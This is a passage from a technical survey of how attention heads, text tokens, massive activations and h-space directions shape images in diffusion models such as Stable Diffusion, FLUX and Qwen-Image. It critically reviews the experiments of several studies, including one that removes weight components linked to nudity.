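To test the scores, Park and colleagues weakened the heads one after another, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. They weakened each head by multiplying its maps of the prompt's words by −2, and found that factors below zero work well for this. Multiplying by −2 reverses and doubles what the head normally writes from those words, whereas ablation would set it to zero. In one example, a copper object lost its copper look after they had weakened the 11 most relevant heads for material. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had weakened 71. The test therefore shows that these heads can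 remove a property from the image, but not that the model needs them to produce it.

They plotted the CLIP score for the target words as the weakening progressed and measured the area between the curves for the two orders. A larger area means the order matters more. They also did this for three random orders of the heads.

| Concept | HRV order | Mean of three random orders | Best random order |
|---|---|---|---|
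| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 0.27 | 4.29 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | 1.96 | 8.38 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −0.50 | 2.20 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 0.10 | 3.02 |
| Colour | 7.33 | 0.04 | 5.33 |
| Material | 6.63 | 1.86 | 5.85 |

The HRV order outperforms the random orders for every concept, but for colour and material, one of only three random orders came close. The evidence is much stronger for patterns and image style. For five of the nine concepts tested, including colour, the test words were not in the list used for scoring, so the scores carry over to new words.

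The evidence for selectivity is mostly pictures. For "a plastic car melting" in SDXL, weakening the heads for physical and chemical processes removed the melting before the car, though the plastic also changed early on. Weakening the heads for vehicles removed the car first. The CLIP curves can't establish selectivity because the score for "copper" also falls if the whole object disappears.

Park and colleagues computed the scores separately for each denoising step and found almost no difference between steps. But the method failed for facial expressions, which SDXL draws correctly, because the order in which they weakened heads made no meaningful difference. A sofa disappeared after they weakened the 211 most relevant of SDXL's 1,300 cross-attention heads, so even where the method works, it often finds a large group of heads.

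### Using the scores

Stable Diffusion often misinterprets words with two meanings. Given "a vase in lavender color", it may draw the plant. Park and colleagues multiplied the word's attention map in each head by a factor equal to twice the head's score for the intended meaning minus its score for the other meaning. If colour is intended, a head that scores 3 for colour and 0.5 for plants gets a factor of 5.5, and a head with the reverse scores gets −2. They generated ten images for each of ten prompts that the model often misinterprets. According to human raters, the share of images showing the wrong meaning fell from 63.0% to 15.9%.

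This reweighting could hardly separate the colour from the plant if every head treated "lavender" alike, so the result supports the idea that heads specialise to some degree. The reweighting was less selective in SDXL, where a correction for "a rose-colored vase" tended to tint most of the image. For "a single rusted nut", the correction removed the edible nut but didn't produce the metal one.

In a later study, Park and colleagues found a similar division in the maps. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", Stable Diffusion drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map for the word "mouse" from the 30 heads most relevant to animals covered only the animal, while the map from the 30 heads most relevant to electronics covered only the computer mouse.

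The scores also improved image editing. Prompt-to-Prompt keeps the old image's maps when the prompt changes, which makes it hard to change a style or the weather. Park and colleagues kept the edited word's own map and multiplied it in each head by the relevant score. Raters chose their results about 2.4 times as often as the next-best method's for style changes, and 2.5 times as often for weather changes. Some of the gain over plain Prompt-to-Prompt may come from no longer copying the old map for that word, rather than from the head scores.

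For neglected objects, weighting the heads' maps by the scores before Attend-and-Excite averages them raised the CLIP score of the worse-matched animal in a pair from 0.202 to 0.208. Attend-and-Excite alone had already raised it from 0.161, so the weighting added little.

### Taking apart what a head writes

Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied the other half of the head. They applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

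$$W_{OV}^{(h)}=\sum_i \sigma_i^{(h)}\,u_i^{(h)}\bigl(v_i^{(h)}\bigr)^\top.$$

Each piece has a direction $u_i$ in the space of text vectors, a direction $v_i$ in the space of the head's output, and a strength $\sigma_i$. For each piece, the head takes the dot product of a token's vector with $u_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and writes $v_i$ scaled by the result. Within a head, the $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_i$.

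To find the pieces tied to a concept, Bae and colleagues compare two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They average the token vectors of each prompt into a single vector, $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ or $\bar c_{\text{concept}}$, and compute

$$\Delta s_i^{(h)}=\sigma_i^{(h)}\left(\langle\bar c_{\text{concept}},u_i^{(h)}\rangle-\langle\bar c_{\text{base}},u_i^{(h)}\rangle\right).$$

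If a piece has strength 5 and the two dot products differ by 0.02, its score is 0.1. A piece with strength 1.5 and a difference of 0.4 scores 0.6, so a weaker piece can matter more for the concept. In the examined heads, the important pieces were spread over the whole range of strengths. The score for a whole head is the length of the vector of its pieces' scores, $\lVert\Delta s^{(h)}\rVert_2$.

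They then rank the pieces of all heads together by the absolute value of $\Delta s_i^{(h)}$, put the top $k$ percent into a set $S_c$, and change the weights:

$$\widetilde W_{OV}^{(h)}=W_{OV}^{(h)}+(\alpha-1)\sum_{i:(h,i)\in S_c}\sigma_i^{(h)}\,u_i^{(h)}\bigl(v_i^{(h)}\bigr)^\top.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ changes nothing, and setting $\alpha=0$ removes the selected pieces, which is called spectral nullification. Values above 1 amplify the concept. Selection needs no generated images and ignores the attention maps, so a piece can rank high even if its head rarely attends to the relevant word.

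With all other pieces deleted, the pieces selected for neon light produced glowing outlines, and those selected for artistic styles produced stylistic patterns without a scene. The pieces selected for nudity produced whole human figures with their surroundings. This suggests that the method separates a style from its subject better than it separates nudity from people.

Bae and colleagues also found that the words closest to the nudity pieces in the two top-scoring heads included "nude" and "topless". This is weak evidence, because they started from the difference between prompts with and without nudity and projected it onto those pieces. Projecting it onto random pieces might give similar words, and would have been a useful control.

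Deleting the pieces had a large effect. The test removed the 20% of pieces ranked highest for nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used five sets of prompts that tend to produce nude images, most of them built to get past safety measures. *Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) added a version that varies its strength and its selection of pieces from step to step. The table gives the percentage of images that a nudity detector flagged. SLD-Strong is an older method that steers generation away from unsafe content without changing the weights.

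| Prompt set | Unmodified | Spectral nullification | Step-adapted version | SLD-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell K16 | 97.9 | 41.1 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell K38 | 94.7 | 35.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Ring-A-Bell K77 | 87.4 | 30.5 | 21.0 | 6.3 |
| I2P | 25.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 68.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| P4D | 69.8 | 18.5 | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 50.7 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

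Deleting one set of pieces reduced nudity on all the prompt sets, which is good evidence that the effect is real and stable across prompts. It is less clear that the effect is selective. Neither study reports deleting an equal number of random pieces for comparison, and Bae and colleagues found that deleting more than 30% of the pieces can damage the whole image. Bandara and colleagues found that spectral nullification lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.54 to 30.64. Some loss is expected, since the deleted pieces also carried parts of harmless words.

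If each concept needed a fifth of all pieces to itself, there would be room for only five concepts. Bae and colleagues compared the top 10% of pieces for each concept and report little overlap between most concepts, but more between Van Gogh and Monet. They measure overlap as the number of shared pieces divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. Two random sets, each containing 10% of the pieces, would score about 0.05.

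Bandara and colleagues also measured how concentrated a concept's contribution is in particular heads, using six prompt pairs for each of 36 concepts. The top five of the 128 heads accounted for 23.0% of the contribution for content such as nudity or weapons, 22.3% for objects and 18.0% for styles. If the contribution were spread evenly, five heads would account for 3.9%. The other 123 heads still supplied more than three quarters of the contribution in each category.

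The contribution also changes over the run. In a 30-step run, half of the total contribution for content concepts had occurred by about step 4, compared with step 6 for objects and step 9 for styles. Nullification during only the first five steps reduced the P4D rate from 69.8% to 37.9%, while nullification during only the last ten reduced it to 67.4%. This is consistent with the finding that Head Relevance Vectors (HRVs) hardly vary between steps, because an HRV vote depends on which concept a head favours at a step and not on how much the head writes.

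The step-adapted version removes more nudity than nullification, even though it changes only some of the pieces that nullification deletes, and none of them more strongly. Deleting the remaining pieces must therefore have made nudity more likely. This may be because the ranking uses absolute values, so it also selects pieces that become less active when the prompt mentions nudity. If some of those pieces help to draw clothes, deleting them would increase nudity.

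### One head at a time

These experiments all change many heads together. *Patch Explorer* (2025) comes closer to testing the claim about a single head. It is an interactive tool for changing individual heads at chosen layers and steps, and its users could add a unicorn's horn to a horse. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) disturbs selected heads and uses the result to guide generation. Guiding with some single heads strengthened one property, such as darkness, shadow or colour, and combining heads combined their effects. Both studies are evidence that changing heads affects the image. But the second found interpretable heads only occasionally, and one example does not show how a head behaves on other prompts.

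Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, tested every head, one at a time, on prompts in which one concept crowds out another. For example, "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" usually gives a castle and no coaster. They multiplied the head's attention scores by 0.00001 before the softmax, which makes the scores nearly equal. The head still writes an output, but every token gets about the same weight at every position.

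Disturbing a single head solved the problem for 136 of 300 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for 36 of 300 in version 2.1. Even so, the test was lenient, because a prompt counted as solved if any head worked, and the test set included prompts for which up to three of ten seeds already gave an acceptable image. A disturbance that merely changed the composition, as a new seed would, could therefore succeed by luck. Disturbing two or three heads of a layer together mostly damaged the images in version 1.4 and changed little in 2.1. Jeong and Lee conclude that many heads contribute to the dominance, whereas memorized images more often depended on a few.

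Heads specialize much more clearly in small models. In one transformer from *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, stopping a single head from reading the relation words cut accuracy on spatial relations from 67% to 33%, while other heads had negligible effects. No comparable test has confirmed a head for colour in Stable Diffusion.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) removed one word from the prompt instead of altering a head. They kept the seed fixed and recorded how much each token contributed in each head of Stable Diffusion before and after the removal. Their "spike score" measures how much the two distributions of token contributions differ. They report that heads specialize in ways that vary over the denoising steps.

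Because the seed is fixed, any difference between the two runs comes from the missing word. But a high spike score does not show that the head caused the change in the picture. Removing "red" also changes the encoder's vectors for later words, and after a few steps the image is different, which alters the queries in every head. A head may score high because it responds to a change that other heads made. One could test whether a head has an effect by generating the image from the prompt without "red", copying in that head's output from the original run, and checking whether the red returns. Repeating this with other heads, colours and seeds would test whether the effect is specific to that head and colour and whether it holds across seeds.

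Even a head that passed all three tests might matter only when the prompt includes a colour. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* starts from the observation that a model may determine unspecified details differently from specified ones. For example, a head that carries "red" from the prompt to a car may have no part in choosing the colour when the prompt is only "a car".

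## Joint attention in diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image use joint attention, which updates the text tokens along with the image tokens. A word's vector can therefore hold information that was not in the prompt, such as whether the object the word names has appeared in the picture yet.

### The four parts of the matrix

With the text tokens listed first and the image tokens after them, the attention matrix of one head splits into four parts:

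$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{\text{text}\to\text{text}}&A_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\\A_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}&A_{\text{image}\to\text{image}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the attention matrix belongs to a token that receives information, and each column to a token that supplies it. In the text-to-text part, words receive information from each other, as they did in the encoder. In the text-to-image part, words receive information from image patches. In the image-to-text part, patches receive information from words, as in a U-Net's cross-attention. The image-to-image part is self-attention among patches. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) points out that a U-Net handles image-to-text and image-to-image attention in separate layers. It has no text-to-image part.

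In FLUX.1 at 512×512 pixels, the image-to-text part has 1,024 rows and 512 columns, or two ninths of the whole matrix. The softmax runs over a full row, so a word's weight depends on the scores of the image patches as well as those of the other words. The earlier patch gave scores of 2, 1 and 0 to "red", "cube" and "table". If it also gives a score of 0 to each of 100 image patches, the denominator rises from 11.11 to 111.11 and the weight of "red" falls from 0.67 to 0.067, but the ratio of the weights of "red" and "cube" stays the same. A word's map can therefore be faint just because the patches attend mostly to each other.

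The text-to-image part of the attention changes the word vectors. The first block adds a weighted average of image values to the vector at "cube". The second block computes the key and value of "cube" from this changed vector, and so on through the network. Each denoising step starts again from the text encoder's output, so only the image latent carries information from one step to the next.

### Maps from concept tokens

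An ordinary map exists only for words in the prompt, and adding a word to get its map would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* avoids this with extra tokens that read from the image without affecting it. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses some one-token concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and T5 turns each into a vector.
2. In each double-stream block, the program computes queries, keys and values for the concepts, using the weights that the block applies to prompt tokens.
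3. The concept tokens attend to the image patches and to each other. The image and prompt tokens attend only to themselves, as usual, so the picture comes out exactly the same.
4. The block's remaining weights update the concept vectors, which then go on to the next block. Each concept therefore changes with the image much as a prompt word would.
5. For each patch, the program takes the dot product of the patch's attention output $o_x$ with each concept's attention output $o_c$, and applies a softmax over the concepts. It averages the resulting maps over several blocks.

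The study tested the maps on photographs with hand-drawn outlines. It encoded each photograph, added noise up to the middle of the schedule, and ran FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled version of FLUX.1. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images with one main object each. The study also used 930 single-class images from PascalVOC and a larger PascalVOC set of 1,449 that includes images with several classes. The scores below are percentages. Unlike mean average precision (mAP), mean intersection over union (mIoU) depends on the cutoff used to turn a map into an outline.

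| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation, mIoU | ImageNet-Segmentation, mAP | PascalVOC single class, mIoU | PascalVOC single class, mAP | PascalVOC several classes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 88.3 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights in FLUX | 59.9 | 87.2 | 54.8 | 89.1 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 | 90.2 | 51.4 |

On single-class PascalVOC images, the output maps gain almost 22 points of mIoU over the attention weights but only about one point of mAP. Much of the mIoU gain must come from the cut-off, which was the map's mean value and seems to suit the output maps better. On images with several classes, the score nearly doubled. This result is more convincing because the program used no cut-off and assigned each patch to its highest-scoring concept.

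The arithmetic suggests why outputs locate objects better than weights do. If patch $x$ gives token $j$ the weight $a_{xj}$, and concept $c$ gives token $k$ the weight $b_{ck}$, then within a head

$$o_x\cdot o_c=\sum_{j,k}a_{xj}\,b_{ck}\,(v_j\cdot v_k).$$

An attention weight depends on how well one query matches one key, whereas the output score compares averages of all the values that the patch and the concept attend to. A patch on a dog's flank may match "dog" poorly by itself, but the score is high if the patch and the concept both attend to the rest of the dog, because their outputs then average similar values.

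The study's ablations fit this explanation. mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation was 29.7 with value vectors, taken before attention, and 71.0 with attention outputs. The score for outputs fell to 34.9 when the concept tokens could attend only to each other, and to 62.0 when they could attend only to the image. Attending to the other concepts therefore helps too, perhaps because it keeps their vectors distinct.

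A ConceptAttention map for "dog" shows where in an image FLUX's vectors resemble its vector for "dog". The map is not evidence that a word caused the dog to appear, since FLUX did not generate the photographs being mapped and the concept need not be in the prompt. Prompt-to-Prompt gives evidence of how words affect the generated image, but for U-Nets.

### Signs that an object is missing

Because word vectors take in information from the image, the vector for "zebra" could differ depending on whether a zebra has appeared yet. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors. They generated images with FLUX.1-dev from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". They used two recognition models to label each object as present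 in or absent from the finished image, and kept only the cases where the two models agreed. For each attention head, they trained a probe to predict this label from the key vector of the object's word.

Probes in the early blocks did hardly better than chance. In the middle blocks, the best head reached 91.0%, and 300 of the 1,368 heads exceeded 80%. The poor early results suggest that the information comes from the image, not the text encoder. Measurements in the encoder could still predict omissions, as *TIE* claims, because a linear probe on one word's key could miss what those measurements capture.

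The probes' predictions also change as the image forms. At first, before anything has appeared, they predict "missing" for almost every object. In the example with the car and the book, the predicted probability that each object was present began to rise at the step where that object became visible in the estimate of the clean image.

Baek and colleagues then tested whether this signal has an effect. For each head, they subtracted the average key of words whose object was present from the average key of words whose object was missing. Call the resulting direction $\theta$, scaled to length one. They changed the key $k_c$ of each object word during the first 15 of 30 steps:

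$$k_c\leftarrow k_c+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the keys along that direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This pushes the key further toward "missing". The table gives the share of correct images from FLUX.1-dev for prompts with two, four and six objects.

| Change to the keys | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
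| Toward "missing", 300 best heads | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Toward "present", same heads | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Random direction, same heads | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Toward "missing", 300 random heads | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The opposite effects of the two directions are good evidence that the direction matters. But for six objects, a random direction achieved more than half of the improvement, so some of the improvement comes from disturbing these keys in any direction. A test on 100 failed images shows that the choice of word also matters. The missing object appeared in 70 of the new images when Baek and colleagues changed only the key of its word, but in 14 when they changed the keys of the words for objects that were already there.

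The paper describes the method as making the model aware of the omission. A simpler explanation is that image patches attend more to a word whose key resembles that of a missing object. If so, the method would work much like Attend-and-Excite, but by changing the word instead of the latent. Measuring the word's share of attention before and after the change would test this. The method sometimes produces too many copies of an object, which would be expected if it strengthens the word regardless of what the picture already shows.

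*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a different change to the text tokens that brings out unusual combinations, such as an Eiffel Tower made of water. Before each joint attention block, the method moves the prompt's token vectors further from their average. This adds no new information, so the original vectors must already have contained enough to produce the combination. The method does not always work. Over 500 seeds, it moved the vectors closer to the prompt's own direction (its difference from an empty prompt) in about 75% of cases. In the other cases, the unusual element was often still absent.

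### Tokens that name nothing

Newer generators often use a language model as the text encoder and wrap the prompt in a chat template. In Qwen-Image, five template tokens remain after the prompt: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that starts the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that image patches attend to these tokens far more than to the words of the prompt.

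For the prompt "An apple", the five template tokens receive 23% of the image patches' attention on average, and the two prompt tokens receive 2%. Most of the rest goes to other patches. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on larger sets of prompts and on two other models. The table covers only the patches' attention to text.

| Model and prompts | Average prompt tokens | Template tokens | Template's share of attention to text | Attention per template token, relative to a prompt token |
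|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, short English prompts | 7.9 | 5 | 76% | 6.4× |
| Qwen-Image, long English prompts | 82.1 | 5 | 29% | 7.2× |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese prompts | 60.5 | 5 | 36% | 6.2× |
| FLUX.2, short English prompts | 8.1 | 33 | 92% | 3.3× |
| Krea-2-Turbo, short English prompts | 7.9 | 5 | 67% | 3.1× |

Tokens that attract this much attention regardless of their meaning are called attention sinks. They could be harmless places for a head to put attention weight when no other token is useful, so Li and colleagues ran several interventions to find out what the template tokens do.

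The template tokens carry almost no information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Replacing one prompt's template tokens with another's left the object in the image unchanged. Replacing them with a single average over 100 prompts also left it unchanged in most cases, with a median image similarity of 0.99. A few images turned into a generic portrait, which the model also generates from an empty prompt.

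Next, Li and colleagues stopped the template tokens from attending to one group of tokens, in a growing number of blocks. For simplicity, they used a distilled model and a single denoising step. The apple stayed when the template tokens could not read from the prompt, but disappeared within the first two blocks when they could not read from the image. They conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image patches in the first block and moves from the patches to the template tokens in the second, where later blocks can read it. FLUX.1's padding is a close parallel.

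This experiment shows that the picture depends on the template tokens. However, template tokens that cannot read from the image end up with abnormal vectors, and the patches give those vectors a lot of weight, which may be why the apple disappeared. A better test is to replace them with vectors from a run on a different prompt. In their appendix, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of all template tokens from a run on "A banana" into a run on "An apple". The picture changed drastically after only a fraction of the blocks, but it drifted toward the portrait and never became a banana. If the template tokens held the full identity of the object, the copy should have produced a banana. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, hold part of the meaning.

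Copying whole heads, including their image queries, keys and values, did produce a banana. Starting with the heads that attend most to the prompt's words did not transfer the object, but when copying started with those that attend least, about 18% of the 1,440 heads were enough. This shows that a head's attention to a word is a poor guide to its effect on the object. The result is weaker evidence about the template, because the banana may have come through the image tokens.

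To save computation, Li and colleagues pruned the heads that attend most to the prompt's words during the last 80% of the denoising steps. Removing 360 heads cut the computation for joint attention by 20%, and accuracy on GenEval fell only from 76.1 to 74.7. A score that predicts human preference fell proportionally more, from 9.56 to 8.76.

Accuracy was 75.5 without the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt, 69.6 without the 288 that attend most to the template, and 51.3 without 288 chosen at random. The prompt-focused heads are dispensable late in the run. The template-focused heads are also less important than a random set, which probably includes more of the heads that connect image patches to each other. Removing even a few of those breaks the picture into incoherent pieces. Since pruning started only after the first fifth of the steps, the model may still need the prompt-focused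 heads at the beginning, when it determines what to draw.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, give another reason not to equate attention with importance. In Stable Diffusion 3, they blocked the position that received the most attention (the "sink") in each head at each step. Doing this in block 12, where sinks receive about 9.5% of the attention, changed the average CLIP score by only −0.0005 over 553 prompts. The pictures changed about six times as much as when they blocked the same number of random positions. The sinks therefore affect how the picture looks but, as measured by CLIP, aren't necessary for matching the prompt.

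This doesn't refute the result for Qwen-Image, because Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template, and Wu and Summa intervened in at most three blocks and did not determine which tokens were sinks. Sink locations also vary with the model's design. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports sinks near the boundary between text and image, within the text, and at the corners of the image.

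### A few very large channels

Sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention. Massive activations are a different kind of outlier, in which a few channels (coordinates of the residual stream) have values far larger in magnitude than the rest. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, channel 676 has an average value of about −44.5, while the median magnitude of an activation is 0.21. Channels 154 and 1446 are similar outliers in FLUX.1. These channels have large values at every patch of every image.

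Three studies give massive activations seemingly incompatible roles. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu et al., 2025) concludes that they carry little local information. *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao et al., 2025) links them to fine detail. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli et al., 2026) finds that they transfer meaning from one prompt to another. The studies define "massive" differently and used the activations in different ways.

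| | Visual correspondence | Local detail | Transfer between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Gan and colleagues | Gan and colleagues | Turri and colleagues |
| Models | PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX.1 | FLUX.1 (two versions), FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image, SANA 1.5 |
| Channels | One or two, about 100 times the median | One or two | The 12 largest for outlines, usually the 1,024 largest for transfer |
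| Intervention | Normalize or remove them when extracting features | Set them to zero after one block | Set them to zero in all blocks, or copy them between runs |
| Measurement | Matching points between two photographs | Prompt match and image quality | Similarity to both original images |

The correspondence study measured how much each channel varies from patch to patch. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the largest channel had a variance of only 0.50 around its mean of −44.5, while the tenth largest had a variance of 2.36 around a mean of −0.18. A value that is nearly the same in every patch cannot help distinguish an ear from a paw. Because this value is also so large, it makes all patch vectors point in nearly the same direction, which hides the differences needed to match points between photographs.

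In the detail study, the researchers set the massive channels to zero after one block and then ran the rest of the network. Objects, colours and layout stayed the same, but textures, eyes and hair got worse. In Stable Diffusion 3, the altered images beat the originals in 51% of comparisons on CLIP score but only 3% on HPSv2.1, a score trained on human preferences. HPSv2.1 measures general quality, so the evidence that the damage is specific to fine detail comes mainly from the example images. Zeroing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. The size of the massive channels varied with the denoising step but barely changed across 1,000 prompts.

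A nearly constant channel can still affect detail. Before each attention or MLP layer, the network normalizes every vector by its spread. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 2,432 channels. If the others have a typical size of 0.3, one channel at −44.5 accounts for most of the spread, and setting it to zero makes the others about three times as large after normalization. The loss of detail may come from this change of scale. Removing random channels does not control for the change, because those channels are small. Holding the massive channel at its average value would be a better test, since that removes any information the channel carries about the picture but keeps the scale.

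*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, keeps the claim about detail but softens the one about local information. Once normalized, the maps of the massive channels do show useful spatial patterns, and adding them to the other features improves matching.

Turri and colleagues ranked channels by the size of their average value and always took a fixed number. The 12 largest channels separated the main subject from the background with an mIoU of about 0.5 at the best layer of FLUX.2-klein, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 smallest. This is consistent with the low variance the correspondence study measured, because a set of 12 also includes channels that vary a lot between patches, like the tenth largest in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

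The transfer experiment ran two prompts from the same noise and copied the 1,024 largest channels from one run into the other, in the middle layers and only within the subject's outline. The result combined the two images, for example by placing one prompt's subject in the other's scene. In FLUX.1, 1,024 channels are a third of the total, so "a few channels" understates how much was copied. An appendix compares these channels with 1,024 random ones and with the 1,024 smallest, using the same outline. The score multiplies the result's similarity to each of the two images, as measured by the vision model DINOv2, so it is high only if the result resembles both.

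| Model | Largest channels | Random channels | Smallest channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20.1 | 14.8 | 18.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| SANA 1.5 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The largest channels clearly stand out only in Qwen-Image. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA 1.5, the smallest channels transfer the subject about as well as the largest, so meaning seems to be spread over many channels in these models. Sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of channels, suit that case better than ranking single channels.

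The measurements in the three studies are compatible, but their general claims conflict. Zeroing one or two channels in one block leaves the subject intact. Turri and colleagues found that zeroing the largest channels in every block also damages the match to the prompt, but this much stronger intervention may simply break the network. They also found that copying fewer channels keeps the result closer to the starting image, as expected if the very largest channels hold little of the prompt's meaning. Copying only channels 154 and 1446 between two runs of FLUX.1-dev would settle the question for that model. If the subject does not carry over, the transfer depends on the hundreds of smaller channels that Turri and colleagues copied along with them.

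## Semantic directions in the U-Net bottleneck

A direction is a vector that usually mixes many channels, and adding it to a model's activations during generation changes one visible property, such as whether a face smiles. The best-known directions are in h-space, the activations at the narrowest point of a U-Net. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) introduced h-space using models that take no prompt and each generate one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches.

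In a face model that works directly on 256×256 pixels, h-space has 512 channels on an 8×8 grid at every denoising step. That is 32,768 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the image. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, treat the activations from all steps as one point in h-space, so a direction can change the activations differently at each step.

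### Shifting half of the update

To edit real photographs without retraining the model, Kwon and colleagues first run the denoising process backwards, which gives a noisy image from which the model can rebuild the photograph almost exactly. They then add a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck while running the process forwards.

Without fresh noise, one denoising step combines the predicted clean image, $\hat x_0=(z_t-b_t\epsilon_\theta)/a_t$, with some of the predicted noise:

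$$z_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\hat x_0+b_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta.$$

Suppose the shift in the bottleneck changes the predicted noise by $\Delta\epsilon$. If both terms use the changed prediction, the result moves by

$$\Delta z_{t-1}=\left(b_{t-1}-\frac{a_{t-1}b_t}{a_t}\right)\Delta\epsilon.$$

The two terms have opposite signs and almost cancel. For example, if image and noise have equal weight at the current step, $a_t=b_t=0.7071$, and the next step has $a_{t-1}=0.7107$ and $b_{t-1}=0.7035$, the clean-image term contributes $-0.7107\,\Delta\epsilon$ and the noise term $+0.7035\,\Delta\epsilon$. Their sum is about $-0.007\,\Delta\epsilon$.

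The asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp, avoids this cancellation by using the shifted prediction only for the clean image:

$$z_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\,\hat x_0(h_t+\Delta h_t)+b_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(h_t).$$

In the example, the edit is now about a hundred times as strong. But each step requires a second pass through the network, because the program has to compute the prediction both with and without the shift.

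Kwon and colleagues call the symmetric change negligible, but this is true only of a single small step. Rearranging the ordinary update gives

$$z_{t-1}=\frac{a_{t-1}}{a_t}z_t+\left(b_{t-1}-\frac{a_{t-1}b_t}{a_t}\right)\epsilon_\theta,$$

so the network's entire prediction is multiplied by the same small number. If that made a change negligible over a whole run, the network could not draw anything. Larger steps also cancel less. If 40 steps replace 1,000, so that each one covers 25 of the steps above, the two contributions are about $-0.80$ and $+0.60$, and a quarter of the edit remains.

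Haas and colleagues shifted both terms, and the edits still worked. The two procedures gave very similar results once the strength of the direction was adjusted. Asyrp therefore amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for one. Later methods still used it, from *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026).

Kwon and colleagues edit only during the early, noisy steps. They stop roughly where the predicted clean image comes within an LPIPS distance of 0.33 of the original. For a smile, they edit from step 1,000 down to step 513, but they continue to step 321 to turn a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait. The model then denoises as usual, with some fresh noise added near the end to improve quality.

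In a survey of 80 people, respondents preferred these edits to DiffusionCLIP's in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces and in 63% for Pixar and Neanderthal faces. DiffusionCLIP retrains the whole model for each edit. The 95% figure is less reliable because there were no official DiffusionCLIP models for smiling and sad faces, so Kwon and colleagues had to train their own.

### What the first experiments tested

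Kwon and colleagues claim four properties for h-space and test each by changing activations and looking at the pictures.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect on different images | Find the shift that makes one face smile, and add it to other faces | The other faces smile too. A shift found in the same way for the predicted noise distorts them |
| Linearity | Multiply a shift by positive and negative factors, and add several shifts together | Gradual changes in both directions, and combined attributes |
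| Robustness | Add a random vector as long as the smile shift | Small changes in a realistic face. Random changes to the predicted noise distort it severely |
| Consistency across steps | Replace the separate shifts for each step with their average | Almost the same edit for ordinary facial attributes, with small differences for styles such as Pixar |

A reproduction, *asyrp extension*, obtained the same kinds of edits and the same linearity, though not the original CLIP-based scores.

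The results of the robustness test may be due more to the rest of the network than to h-space. A random vector added at the bottleneck passes through the upsampling half of the U-Net, which has learned to produce plausible predictions, whereas a random change to the predicted noise alters the image directly.

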